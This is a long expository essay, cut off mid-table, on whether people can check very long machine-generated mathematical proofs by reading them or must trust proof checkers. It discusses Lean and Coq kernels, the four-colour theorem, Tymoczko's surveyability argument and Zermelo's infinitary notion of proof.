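# Can People Verify Long Machine-Generated Proofs by Reading Them, or Must They Rely on Proof Checkers?

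## What proofs, formal derivations and proof checkers are

A mathematical proof is a deductive argument that establishes a statement from assumptions and results already proved. For most of history, mathematicians wrote proofs for one another to read, and a result became a theorem when competent readers had checked the argument and found no errors. Since the 1970s, some proofs have relied on computers for parts too long to check by hand, and AI systems now write entire proofs as computer code. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, has had such a proof since November 2026. Programs have checked all 17 million lines of it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and nobody has read it through.

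Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about what a long machine-generated proof is and what people can learn from it. Much of the disagreement depends on the difference between proofs that people write for each other and proofs that a program can check.

### Informal proofs and formal derivations

The proofs in journals and textbooks are informal, meaning that they are written in ordinary mathematical language, a mix of prose and symbols, for readers who can fill in small steps. An informal proof can still be rigorous, and the term covers rigorous proofs in leading journals as well as schoolbook proofs about triangles. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, find it puzzling that mathematicians reach a striking degree of agreement about informal proofs, even though these have gaps, rely on tacit assumptions and fairly often contain local mistakes.

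A formal derivation is a finite list of statements in a fixed symbolic language, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a stated rule. The idea goes back about a century to David Hilbert. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a version whose only rule is modus ponens, which allows a statement B to be added if the list already contains some statement A and A ⇒ B ("if A, then B"). Nesterov adds that, to his knowledge, no mathematician has ever tried to publish an article with its proofs in this form.

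A small example shows the difference. Let n be a whole number. The informal argument runs:

> If n is a multiple of six, then n is even. If n is even, then n² is a multiple of four. So if n is a multiple of six, then n² is a multiple of four.

Write P for "n is a multiple of six", Q for "n is even" and R for "n² is a multiple of four". The derivation below takes the first two sentences as premises, which here play the part of axioms; a fuller one would derive them from axioms for arithmetic. It also needs two axioms of logic. These are patterns, and any statements may take the places of X, Y and Z:

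- Axiom 1: X ⇒ (Y ⇒ X)
- Axiom 2: (X ⇒ (Y ⇒ Z)) ⇒ ((X ⇒ Y) ⇒ (X ⇒ Z))

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q ⇒ R | premise |
| 2 | (Q ⇒ R) ⇒ (P ⇒ (Q ⇒ R)) | Axiom 1, with Q ⇒ R for X and P for Y |
| 3 | P ⇒ (Q ⇒ R) | modus ponens, from lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | (P ⇒ (Q ⇒ R)) ⇒ ((P ⇒ Q) ⇒ (P ⇒ R)) | Axiom 2, with P for X, Q for Y, R for Z |
| 5 | (P ⇒ Q) ⇒ (P ⇒ R) | modus ponens, from lines 3 and 4 |
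| 6 | P ⇒ Q | premise |
| 7 | P ⇒ R | modus ponens, from lines 6 and 5 |

Checking line 5 means comparing strings of symbols. Line 4 must consist of line 3 in brackets, then an arrow, then line 5 in brackets. It does, so line 5 passes. Whoever compares them doesn't need to know that P is about multiples of six, or even that the arrow means "if … then". Every line would still pass if P stood for a statement about chess. If the last line had been R ⇒ P, the check would have failed, because that statement fits neither axiom and does not follow from the lines above by modus ponens.

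People consider meaning when they choose the rules. Modus ponens never leads from true statements to a false one, and a person who has seen this once need not think about it again at each line. But checking the lines does not catch a false premise. If P stands for "n is a multiple of three", line 6 is false, yet all seven lines still pass. The conclusion is then that the square of every multiple of three is a multiple of four, which is false for n = 3.

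### Proof checkers, proof assistants and formalization

The test at each line is mechanical, so a program can carry it out. A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects a formal derivation by testing every step against the rules. A proof assistant is larger software in which people or AI systems write derivations and have them checked. Proof assistants can also construct parts of a proof (Harrison, 2008). Such tools once seemed impossible. In 1966 Bourbaki, the collective name of a group of mostly French mathematicians, said that writing out mathematics in a fully formal language was absolutely unrealizable, a remark Hales (2014) uses as the epigraph to *Developments in Formal Proofs*.

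It became practical because the software supplies most of the small steps. The user of a proof assistant typically writes short commands, called tactics, and each tactic searches for the next stretch of the derivation. Tactics can be large, complicated programs with faults of their own, so a kernel checks the finished derivation. The kernel is the small part of the proof assistant on whose correctness everything else depends. In Rocq (formerly Coq), according to its manual, tactics gradually build an object that the kernel then verifies. A faulty tactic can waste the user's time, but a sound kernel will reject any invalid proof the tactic produces. A small kernel is also easier for people to inspect. The kernel of the proof assistant HOL Light has fewer than 500 lines, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*.

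Lean, the proof assistant in which the Riemann hypothesis proof exists, is also a programming language. The argument about P, Q and R takes one line in it:

`theorem chain (P Q R : Prop) (h1 : P → Q) (h2 : Q → R) : P → R := fun p => h2 (h1 p)`

The statement comes before the sign `:=`, and the proof comes after it. Lean treats a proof of P → Q as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Given a proof p of P, h1 produces a proof of Q, and h2 uses that to produce a proof of R. This derivation is a nested expression, whereas Hilbert's was a list, but checking it is the same kind of work. The kernel tests whether each part has the form that the rules require.

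Few people start from bare axioms, because they can build on Mathlib, a library of Lean definitions and theorems that its community has written and reviewed. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that it has more than two million lines and covers most undergraduate mathematics and a good part of graduate study. A new proof can cite a Mathlib theorem much as a journal article cites an earlier result, except that the kernel has checked the cited theorem's proof too.

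Formalization is the translation of an informal statement or proof into the language of a proof assistant. Until recently, people did this slowly, by hand. Taylor, a mathematician with little programming experience, reports that he and a collaborator formalized two of their papers in Lean within a month of starting in February 2026, with language models writing the code. He had learned enough from about ten hours of classes to check that the formal versions were right.

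Formalizing a statement is a different task from formalizing a particular proof of it. DeDeo and Duede illustrate this with a flawed version of Euclid's argument that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest prime, and let M be the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to N, plus one. No number from 2 to N divides M, so the argument concludes that M is prime, which is a contradiction. But M may instead be a product of primes larger than N. Lean users can easily prove the theorem, but doing so doesn't support the flawed argument. A formal derivation verifies the theorem it proves, but it verifies an informal proof of that theorem only if its steps follow the informal proof's steps.

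### Why formal derivations are long, and those of machines longer

A formal derivation includes every step, even those an informal proof leaves to the reader. In the table above, five of the seven lines spell out the word "so". The length also depends on the rules, as the one-line version in Lean shows, and a good library saves a great deal of repetition. Even so, formal versions in real projects are much larger than informal ones. DeDeo and Duede compared the two versions of the proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about sets of numbers and similar objects that grow little when one adds their members together. The informal proof runs to about 13,000 words and has seventeen labelled theorems, lemmas and the like, or about a hundred items if one also counts numbered formulas and definitions in prose. The Lean version has at least 910 separate declarations. According to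 *FormaTheoria* (2026), which presents a system for formalizing large bodies of published mathematics, one substantial theorem may require tens of thousands of lines of Lean.

Derivations written by AI systems are even longer, partly because of how developers trained the systems. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *ProofOptimizer* that provers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts itself to earn a reward, were rewarded only for correctness. The training did not discourage redundant steps or elaborate methods where simple ones would do. Their example is Seed-Prover's proof of the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The proof has 4,357 lines and is sixteen times as long as its informal counterpart.

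The people who use the proofs have little reason to ask for shorter ones. Langley (2026) observes in *We have proof automation now* that, in principle, once the statement is right, it matters only that a proof exists, not what it contains. He allows two exceptions: software engineers must repair proofs when the software they concern changes, and some complicated proofs exhaust a checker's memory. Both create some pressure to keep proofs short, but far less than a referee who has a month to read them.

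AI can also now write proofs faster than people can read them. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, had groups of AI agents work on several fields of science, and within weeks they had notes, drafts and formal proofs that they thought would take at least several months to review. Anthropic's Lean formalization of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. That is roughly six times the size of Mathlib. Reading it at five seconds per line, for two thousand hours a year, would take one person about nine years.

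### Being a proof, giving knowledge, giving understanding

People who argue about such objects often confuse three questions that can have different answers: whether the object is a proof, whether someone can know from it that the theorem is true, and whether it lets them understand the theorem.

Whether something is a proof depends on its own properties, not on whether anyone has read it. A formal derivation is correct if every step obeys the rules, even if nobody has opened the file that contains it. Informal proofs have no such test. Many philosophers and mathematicians hold what DeDeo and Duede call the Standard View, that an informal proof is correct if it indicates that someone could produce a formal derivation. Others reply that good proofs are not good because they indicate this, though it is a useful by-product.

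Knowledge depends on the grounds people have for their beliefs, so a proof in an unopened file gives nobody knowledge. People can also have knowledge without proofs: most people who know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true have never seen a proof of it and rely on the word of experts. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, recall a thought experiment by the philosopher Yehuda Rav about an oracle that rules on the truth of any mathematical statement. Anyone with good reason to trust the oracle could know a great many theorems without having a proof of any of them.

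Understanding a theorem means grasping why it holds and how its proof works, as well as being assured that it is correct. A reader can check the seven-line derivation above completely by comparing symbols, without being told what the letters stand for, but she learns nothing about multiples of six that way. Once she is told what the letters stand for, she knows that the conclusion is true if the premises are. She may still not see the reason, which is that a multiple of six contains a factor of two, so its square contains that factor twice. Understanding can even come from arguments that fail, and Weatherall and Wolfson discuss incorrect attempts at proofs that were exceptionally valuable to mathematicians.

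Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether something is a proof with whether it gives knowledge or understanding. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues that a proof is a message from one mathematician to others, and that a machine-verified proof falls short of being one because it transmits only a single bit ("verified" or "not verified"). But a reader can accept that one bit provides little understanding and still consider the object a proof. One bit may also be enough for knowledge, if it is reliable. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) warns against the opposite and equally easy mistake of concluding that the essential work is done because a verifier has passed a proof. It argues that if a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990, mathematicians would have learned that the theorem was true but would still have had to find everything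 that made the actual proof important.

Four views of long machine proofs differ on whether people must be able to follow them. The first is that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and check all of it. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) traces this idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein and to the dispute over the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a computer in 1976. The second view, held by the logician Ernst Zermelo, is that a proof depends on semantic dependency, in which the truth of some propositions settles the truth of another, whatever the notation and whether or not anyone can follow it. The third is that acceptance by a proof checker is enough for people to know a theorem, even if none of them can follow the derivation. The fourth is that a proof must give people understanding, so a certificate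 of correctness does not achieve a proof's main purpose.

Some of these four views are compatible because they address different questions. Zermelo's view is about the proof itself, and the view that a machine check suffices is about what people can know, so a person can hold both. The same person can also want understanding and think that a 17-million-line derivation has yet to supply it. Requiring surveyability is harder to combine with the other views because it makes a proof's status depend on what human readers can do.

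## The view that a proof must be surveyable by people

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote about the surveyability of proofs in the late 1930s, but surveyability became a practical problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem using computer calculations too long to check by hand. Three years later, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians could not accept the result without changing what they meant by "proof". Much of the later debate concerns his argument, and judging it requires some knowledge of what the computer did.

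### The proof of the four-colour theorem

By the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Countries that meet only at a point may have the same colour, and every country must be in one piece. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852.

The plan of the proof goes back to Alfred Kempe, who published a faulty version in 1879. Kempe assumed that some maps need five colours and considered one with the fewest countries, so that four colours suffice for every map with fewer countries. He then tried to show that such a map cannot exist. He needed to consider only maps in which no country encloses another and no more than three countries meet at a point.

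Appel and Haken explain their plan using two terms, "reducible" and "unavoidable". A configuration (a group of neighbouring countries) is reducible if it cannot occur in the smallest map that needs five colours. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. An unavoidable set of only reducible configurations proves the theorem, because the smallest map that needs five colours would have to contain one of them, which reducibility rules out.

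For example, a country with three neighbours is reducible. Merging it with one of them gives a map with fewer countries, so four colours suffice for the new map. When the country is restored, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one free, so the original map did not need five colours after all. Kempe found correct arguments for countries with two, three and four neighbours, but his argument for five was wrong, as Percy Heawood pointed out in 1890.

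To replace it, Appel and Haken looked for larger configurations by a method called discharging, which Heinrich Heesch had invented. Give each country with k neighbours a charge of 6 − k. Let the map have F countries (counting the region outside it), E borders and N points where three countries meet. Each border separates two countries, so the numbers of neighbours add up to 2E. Three borders end at each point and each border has two ends, so 3N = 2E. Euler's formula for maps says that N − E + F = 2. The total charge is therefore

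6F − 2E = 6F − 6E + 6N = 6 × 2 = 12.

The next step is to move charge between countries by a fixed rule. The total stays at 12, so some country must end up with a positive charge, and the rule limits what can surround it. Appel and Haken illustrate this with a simple rule. Call a country with five neighbours a pentagon and one with six a hexagon; the smallest five-colour map has no country with fewer than five. Each pentagon gives 1/5 of a unit to every neighbour that has seven or more neighbours. A pentagon starts with 1 and loses all of it unless it borders a pentagon or a hexagon. A hexagon starts with 0 and receives nothing. A country with seven neighbours starts with −1, so it ends up positive only if at least six of its neighbours are pentagons, in which case two of those pentagons border each other. A country with eight or more neighbours cannot receive enough to become positive. So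 the map must contain a pentagon that borders another pentagon or a hexagon.

Those two configurations form an unavoidable set, but neither is reducible, so this rule does not prove the theorem. Appel and Haken made about 500 changes to their rules before every configuration in the set was reducible. The final version had 487 rules, according to Wilson's history of the problem. Appel and Haken applied them by hand and examined about 10,000 neighbourhoods of positively charged countries.

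The computers tested reducibility. Every configuration has a ring of countries around it, and the number of ways to colour the ring grows quickly with its size. A ring of fourteen, the largest that Appel and Haken needed, has 199,291 essentially different colourings. The tests took 1,200 hours on three computers and covered more than 2,000 configurations, of which 1,482 went into the published proof. Wilson reports Appel and Haken's estimate that a person working forty hours a week would need about five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations. The referees worked through the discharging from the complete notes but checked reducibility with their own program.

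The part of the 1976 proof of the four-color theorem that people had done by hand was also hard to check, though many critics worried about the computer part. Laurel Appel, one of the children whom Appel and Haken recruited to help, went through 700 pages of the handwork and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typographical. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify the proof, gave up after a week and decided to find their own. Their 1995 proof follows the same plan with 633 configurations and 32 rules, and a computer carries out both parts. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Thomas wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had independently verified all of the supposedly hand-checkable part of the 1976 proof. The most thorough attempt he knew of was by a student, Ulrich Schmidt, who got through about 40 per cent of it in a year.

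Gonthier observed in *Formal Proof* that both proofs still combined a written argument with computer code that nobody could check by inspection. Rerunning the code is weak evidence, because any programming mistake will be there every time. Gonthier therefore formalized the whole theorem in the proof assistant Coq, following the 1995 proof, and finished in 2005. Wilson puts the length of the formalization at about sixty thousand lines. Coq still has to do the calculations. Gonthier proved that a certain program classifies a configuration as reducible only if it is, and Coq then runs that program, which goes through up to twenty million cases for a single configuration. People no longer have to trust the program, but they must trust Coq, and they still cannot go through the cases themselves.

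### Tymoczko's argument

Tymoczko published *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* in 1979, long before Gonthier's work. Womack (1993), in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, a thesis written against Tymoczko's conclusions, lists the three features he attributed to proofs: they are convincing, surveyable and formalizable. A proof is surveyable if a competent mathematician can check it completely, even if that takes months, and formalizable if someone could turn it into a derivation in a formal system. Tymoczko thought that surveyability and formalizability help to explain why proofs convince people.

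Philosophers call knowledge a priori if it does not rest on experience and a posteriori if it does. With these terms, the argument runs as follows:

1. A proof in the traditional sense is convincing, surveyable and formalizable.
2. Appel and Haken's proof is convincing and formalizable, but it is not surveyable, because nobody could go through the reducibility calculations in a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians accept those calculations because they trust the computer and its program, and their grounds for this trust are empirical.
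4. So people know the four-colour theorem only a posteriori, and anyone who still calls it a theorem has changed the concept of proof.

Tymoczko thought that mathematicians had good reason to believe the theorem, but that part of the reason was the result of an experiment. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) lists four common beliefs that he thought would have to change: that people know all theorems a priori, that mathematics has no empirical content, that it relies on proofs and never on experiments, and that its theorems are more certain than anything in natural science.

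Tymoczko supported the step about trust with a story about mathematicians on Mars. One of them, a genius called Simon, proves many theorems in the usual way but sometimes writes only that a proof is too long to give and that he has verified it. The others can reconstruct only some of these proofs. Because Simon is so good, they begin to use his results in their own papers, citing "Simon says" as the justification. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form. If it is more respectable, that is because people have evidence that computers are reliable, and this evidence cannot be a surveyable proof of the result.

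Womack replies that people know how computers work but not how Simon does. That is a good reason to trust a computer more than Simon, but it does not refute Tymoczko, because knowledge of how a particular machine works is also largely empirical.

He also asked whether mathematicians would give up ordinary arithmetic if a supercomputer reported that it was inconsistent, with a proof too complex for anyone to understand. Womack answers that they would be extremely sceptical of a handwritten proof of the same thing. The example tests how firmly people believe in arithmetic more than it tests their trust in computers.

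### Proofs and experiments

In 1971, before the four-colour proof, the number theorist Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had already compared a computer result to an experiment. Wittgenstein, however, had tried to distinguish proofs from experiments, partly by appealing to surveyability.

In his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein wrote that people call something a proof only if it is easy to reproduce, and that they must be able to decide with certainty whether they have the same proof twice, though a change of handwriting or ink does not matter. Mühlhölzer (2006), in *A mathematical proof must be surveyable*, takes him to mean that people can reproduce a proof as they reproduce a picture. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* points out that the proof need not be short or easy to grasp at once. Wittgenstein used the idea against attempts to found mathematics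 on logic or set theory, because the proofs in those systems could not be surveyed. He was not thinking of computers.

Copying a proof differs from repeating an experiment because the result of a proof is part of the proof. If someone multiplies 17 by 24 twice and gets 408 the first time and 418 the second, she has made a mistake, and the second attempt does not count as a calculation of 17 × 24. If a chemist repeats an experiment and gets a different result, both attempts may still have been experiments, and the difference may be worth investigating. Secco and Pereira find this contrast in the work of Shelley Stillwell, who in 1992 drew up a list of such differences from Wittgenstein's remarks.

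In 1987, Stuart Shanker, another reader of Wittgenstein, drew a harsher conclusion than Tymoczko's. He held that Appel and Haken had not proved the theorem but had only found an empirical solution, because they described what a computer did instead of displaying the proof. Secco and Pereira disagree, arguing that the description of the program is also a rule for carrying out the calculation. On their view, someone who followed it by hand would be calculating, however many lifetimes it took, and the machine is calculating too.

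Their answer seems right, and the repetition test supports it. If two runs of the program gave different answers, everyone would look for a fault in one of them, just as they would if two calculations of 17 × 24 disagreed. The proof fails Wittgenstein's stronger requirement that people be able to recognize it as a proof by looking. But Büttner (2017), in *Surveyability and Mathematical Certainty*, argues that this requirement does not match how people use the word "proof", and that one can give it up and still hold that a proof is not an experiment.

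Mathematicians also distinguish between kinds of computer evidence. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, notes that extensive numerical calculations suggest the Riemann hypothesis is true, but nobody accepts them as a proof. Such calculations cover only some of infinitely many cases, whereas Appel and Haken's covered every case their argument needed. Womack draws the line at probabilistic methods, such as Michael Rabin's test for large primes, which has a small chance of giving a wrong answer. She agrees that counting such a result as a proof would bring experiment into mathematics.

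### Being a proof and checking one

Tymoczko's argument assumes that surveyability is part of what a proof is. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to assure themselves that it is correct, but that this is not what makes it a proof. A mathematician who cannot follow a colleague's complicated argument wonders whether he has made a mistake, rather than concluding that he has a proof in some new sense of the word. Teller thought that people should treat a computer's proof the same way. They have already added slide rules, logarithm tables and calculators to their means of checking without changing what they mean by a proof.

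Womack defends a definition of proof that fits this reply. On what she calls the classical conception, a proof is a formal derivation. A sequence of sentences either is a formal derivation or is not, regardless of whether people can recognize it as one or how confident they can be. On this conception, the four-colour theorem has a proof in the old sense, even though people cannot survey it.

Tymoczko's marks are also in tension with each other. Because formal derivations are so long, many readable proofs have formal versions that nobody could read. Tymoczko knew this, and said that people learn that such formal proofs exist mainly through readable arguments. But if a proof must be surveyable, then a readable argument with many small gaps can be a proof while the version with every gap filled is not. This strange result counts in favour of the classical conception.

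Tymoczko would also have to say how surveyable a proof must be. Womack points out that he must mean surveyable in practice, since someone with an unlimited lifespan could check the four-colour proof. Margarita Levin (1981) imagined a proof that no single person could survey, with the calculations shared among the whole population of China. If Tymoczko accepted it as an ordinary proof, he would have little reason to treat the computer's work differently. If he did not, his point would have nothing to do with computers, and he would also have to count many traditional proofs as experiments.

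These replies are effective against the claim that the concept of proof has changed, but less so against the claim that people know the four-colour theorem only a posteriori. In 1976 nobody had a formal derivation of the theorem. Mathematicians had a written argument and a report of what some programs had done, and the report was part of their reason for believing that a derivation existed. In 2008 the logician Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that such knowledge is a posteriori, but he did not think this made it less secure, since a computer's report of having found a proof may deserve more trust than a person's.

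### Trust in ordinary calculation

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker (1980) attacked the argument from the other side. They granted that the four-colour proof rests on empirical evidence, and denied that there was anything new in that. Their example was one that Tymoczko himself had used as a model of a priori proof, Gauss's way of adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Write the numbers in two rows:

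| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … | 49 | 50 |
| 100 | 99 | 98 | 97 | … | 52 | 51 |

Each column adds up to 101 and there are fifty columns, so the sum is 5,050. Detlefsen and Luker argued that to be certain of this, a person must be certain that the method of calculation is sound, that the instructions for it are correct, that whoever calculates has followed them, and that the reported answer is the one the calculation produced. People must believe the same things about Appel and Haken's computer. To the objection that each step of a short calculation is perfectly clear to the mind, they replied that the steps of a calculation are mechanical operations on physical marks, and that nobody needs insight to carry them out.

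Elsie Cerutti and Philip Davis had raised the same issue in 1969, when they used a computer to prove the theorem of Pappus, an old result about points on two lines. The program worked through an expression with 3,072 terms and printed a line stating that it equaled zero. They acknowledged that a programmer could have simply told the machine to print that line out of pique, but replied that people are unreliable too, because they get tired, forget things and want a particular result to come out. Whether a person or a machine does the work, the remedy is to repeat it and ask colleagues to inspect it.

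If Detlefsen and Luker are right, Tymoczko is wrong that the four-colour theorem was the first theorem people knew a posteriori, and far more of mathematics is a posteriori than he claimed. Tymoczko conceded that traditional proofs also depend on empirical conditions but insisted that they offer different guarantees from computer-assisted proofs. Womack thinks the difference is only one of degree.

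The view is better stated using Gottlob Frege's complaint, which Womack quotes, that some mathematicians confuse the grounds of a proof with the mental or physical conditions for giving it. Someone who follows Gauss's argument needs a working memory and decent eyesight, but her reason for believing the answer is that there are fifty columns and each adds up to 101. Someone who hears that the program has finished believes that a particular configuration is reducible because the machine and the program are reliable, which is a different kind of reason, whatever the odds of error.

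Mathematicians often cite a published theorem without having read its proof, relying on the people who wrote and refereed it. But in 1976, even Appel and Haken and their referees had only the computer's output for most of the 1,482 configurations in the proof of the four color theorem. Israel Krakowski replied that the computer had surveyed the reductions step by step. Tymoczko answered that admitting computers to the American Mathematical Society would not solve the problem. Some defenders of machine checking hold that a computer's output can give a priori knowledge, but they need to explain how knowledge can be a priori when it relies on a machine.

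### Checking each step and taking in the whole

Bassler (2006) distinguishes local from global surveyability in *The surveyability of mathematical proof*. As Secco and Pereira explain the terms, a proof is locally surveyable if people can verify it step by step, and globally surveyable if they can understand why the steps are enough to prove the theorem.

A proof can be locally surveyable without being globally surveyable, and vice versa. A reader who checks the seven-line derivation about multiples of six by comparing symbols surveys every step, but may have no idea what it is about. The plan of the four-colour theorem's proof fits into a paragraph, and a reader can also learn the rules by which the programs test a configuration, but nobody can go through all the cases. Secco and Pereira therefore call this proof globally surveyable, and in part locally unsurveyable.

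Tymoczko used "survey" sometimes for seeing a proof at a glance and sometimes for checking it line by line. His argument needs the second sense, local survey. The gap he found in the proof consists of steps that no person has checked, and mathematicians fill it by trusting the computer. Someone who had checked every reduction would have no such gap, even if she had lost sight of the plan. Understanding the plan does not remove the gap. Appel and Haken knew exactly why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would prove the theorem, but they still needed the computer to check that the configurations were reducible.

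His conclusion is therefore less alarming than it sounds. Local survey is the most mechanical part of reading a proof, and few mathematicians seem to have missed it. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, recalls Haken telling a congress in Helsinki that the computer could print the whole proof, perhaps on 30,000 pages, and asking who wanted to see it. Mathematicians more often miss an explanation of why the theorem is true in such proofs, which is a complaint about understanding. Lamberov (2024), in *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof*, adds an intermediate kind of survey, in which a reader grasps elementary steps in groups. This is closer to how people read an ordinary proof than either comparing symbols or contemplating the plan.

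Gamburd thinks recent AI proofs differ from the four-colour proof in this respect. Appel and Haken devised their strategy themselves and could explain it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. AI agents had assembled its strategy from earlier human work. The proof has 166 pages of text, with 616,000 lines of Lean, and when Gamburd wrote, nobody had publicly claimed to have read it all. He supposes people could still read the text, but he expects machines to soon produce proofs that no one could follow in a lifetime. Such a proof would be neither locally nor globally surveyable. Under Tymoczko's argument, it would differ from the four-colour proof only in size, because the argument depends on whether people have checked the steps, not on whether anyone has grasped the plan.

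## Zermelo's view that semantic dependency fixes what is a proof

Womack defends the classical conception, on which a proof is a formal derivation, whether or not anyone can survey it. Ernst Zermelo (1871–1953), the German mathematician who published the first axioms for set theory in 1908, required neither surveyability nor a formal derivation. He held that a proof is a system of propositions, usually infinite, in which the truth of some propositions determines the truth of another. In his view, written signs help people find their way around the system, but the proof does not consist of signs.

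Zermelo's opponents were logicians who wanted to confine mathematics to what people can express in a finite system of signs. He wrote nothing about computers, and "semantic dependency" is a later label for his view.

### What Zermelo wrote

The earliest text is a typed page of five theses about the infinite, dated 17 July 1921 and printed in German and English in van Dalen and Ebbinghaus (1998), *Zermelo and the Skolem Paradox*. Someone has written "42" above the "21", but van Dalen and Ebbinghaus doubt that the page is as late as 1942, because the theses clearly anticipate lectures Zermelo gave in 1929. According to *Zermelo s1921* (2010), a note in the edition of his collected works, he probably never meant to publish the page and used it as a personal manifesto.

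According to the theses, every genuine mathematical proposition is about an infinite domain and combines infinitely many "elementary" sentences. Nobody encounters the infinite in the physical world or in the mind, so mathematicians have to posit it as an idea in Plato's sense. Traditional logic is finitary and cannot serve as a foundation for mathematics. According to the last thesis, deducing a proposition from others is only a "regrouping" of the elementary sentences that underlie them.

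Zermelo developed these ideas in nine lectures in Warsaw in 1929, where he called mathematics the "logic of the infinite". He admitted that nobody can exhibit an infinite domain, but he thought the assumption that such domains exist was justified by its success, because arithmetic could not have developed without it. He also denied that a formal theory of proofs could provide a better foundation, since it is no use resting one formalism on another when people have to think or assume something at some point.

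In September 1931 Zermelo and Kurt Gödel spoke at the same meeting of mathematicians in Bad Elster, where Gödel presented his incompleteness results. When Zermelo published his own talk in 1932, he added an introduction against the "finitary prejudice", his term for the assumption that a fixed, finite system of signs can represent every mathematical notion and theorem. He described notations as "only defective means of our finite intelligence", which people use to gradually approach an infinite that they cannot survey directly.

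In *Projekt Logiki Infinitarnej Ernsta Zermela*, Pogonowski (2006) quotes Zermelo's definitions of proof from the 1932 paper and a longer one from 1935. In 1932 Zermelo defined a proof as a well-founded system of propositions for which the rules of logic allow no division into "true" and "false" that makes the premises true and the theorem false. In 1935 he defined it as a system that contains the theorem, starts from true premises and is well-founded by the relation of "ground" to "consequence". A system is well-founded if every path from a proposition back to its grounds, and then to their grounds, eventually ends.

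Zermelo gave another definition in a letter to Gödel of 29 October 1931, where he described a proof as a system of propositions that, given the premises, can make the truth of the assertion *einsichtig*. Van Dalen and Ebbinghaus translate this word as "reasonable", though "evident" is closer. A proposition is evident to somebody, so this definition, unlike the published ones, mentions a thinker, at least implicitly. Zermelo added that what is evident goes beyond the propositions of any finitary scheme.

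The idea that semantics alone determines what a proof is comes from Pogonowski's reading of the 1935 paper. On this reading, Zermelo understood proof in an absolute sense, which the proofs mathematicians write approximate. In a short English summary, *Zermelo* (2006), Pogonowski adds that Zermelo's notion of proof roughly corresponds to what logicians now call logical consequence. Both descriptions fit the published definitions better than the letter.

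### How elementary sentences settle other propositions

Zermelo's 1935 construction begins with a domain of objects, such as numbers or points, and some basic relations between them. An elementary sentence states that a basic relation holds between particular objects, for example that 2 < 5, 3 + 5 = 8, or a given point lies on two given lines.

Three operations produce all other propositions. The negation of a proposition is true if the proposition is false. A conjunction ("and") is true if all its parts are true, and a disjunction ("or") is true if at least one part is. Zermelo allowed conjunctions and disjunctions to have infinitely many parts, so they can do the work of "all" and "some". "Some number is greater than 5" becomes the infinite disjunction

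5 < 1 or 5 < 2 or 5 < 3 or 5 < 4 or …

and "for every number there is a greater one" becomes an infinite conjunction of such disjunctions, one for each number. The operations can be repeated any number of times, but a path from a proposition to one of its parts, then to a part of that part, and so on, always ends at an elementary sentence.

Zermelo showed that sorting the elementary sentences into true and false ones settles the truth of every other proposition. If some propositions still had no truth value, at least one of them would have only parts with truth values, because the paths downwards all end. It could not be an elementary sentence, since those are already sorted. So it would be a negation, conjunction or disjunction of propositions with truth values, and these would give it a truth value after all.

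A proposition *t* follows from a proposition *s* if *t* is true under every sorting of the elementary sentences into true and false that makes *s* true. Two elementary sentences, A and B, can be sorted in four ways. "A and B" is true under one of them and "A or B" under three, including that one, so "A or B" follows from "A and B". Both propositions consist of the same elementary sentences in different groupings, which is presumably what Zermelo meant by "regrouping". The relation doesn't depend on the notation people use for the two propositions or on whether anyone has noticed it.

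Zermelo concluded that every proposition that follows from *s* can also be proved from *s*, though at first only in an absolute, "infinitistic" sense. Such a proof goes through the parts of both propositions, *s* and the one that follows from it, then the parts of those parts and so on, usually infinitely many in all.

### An example: Goldbach's conjecture

According to a conjecture that goes back to a 1742 letter by Christian Goldbach, every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. The first cases are 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5 and 10 = 3 + 7. Suppose the conjecture is true.

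If the domain is the positive whole numbers and the basic relations are addition and multiplication, the statement that 5 is prime is an infinite conjunction: 2 × 2 ≠ 5, 2 × 3 ≠ 5, and so on for every pair of numbers above 1. The table starts with the case of the number 8 and ends with the full conjecture.

| Level | Proposition | Why it is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 + 5 = 8; 2 × 2 ≠ 3; 2 × 2 ≠ 5; 2 × 3 ≠ 5; … | facts about particular numbers |
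| 1 | 3 is prime; 5 is prime | no two numbers above 1 have 3 or 5 as their product |
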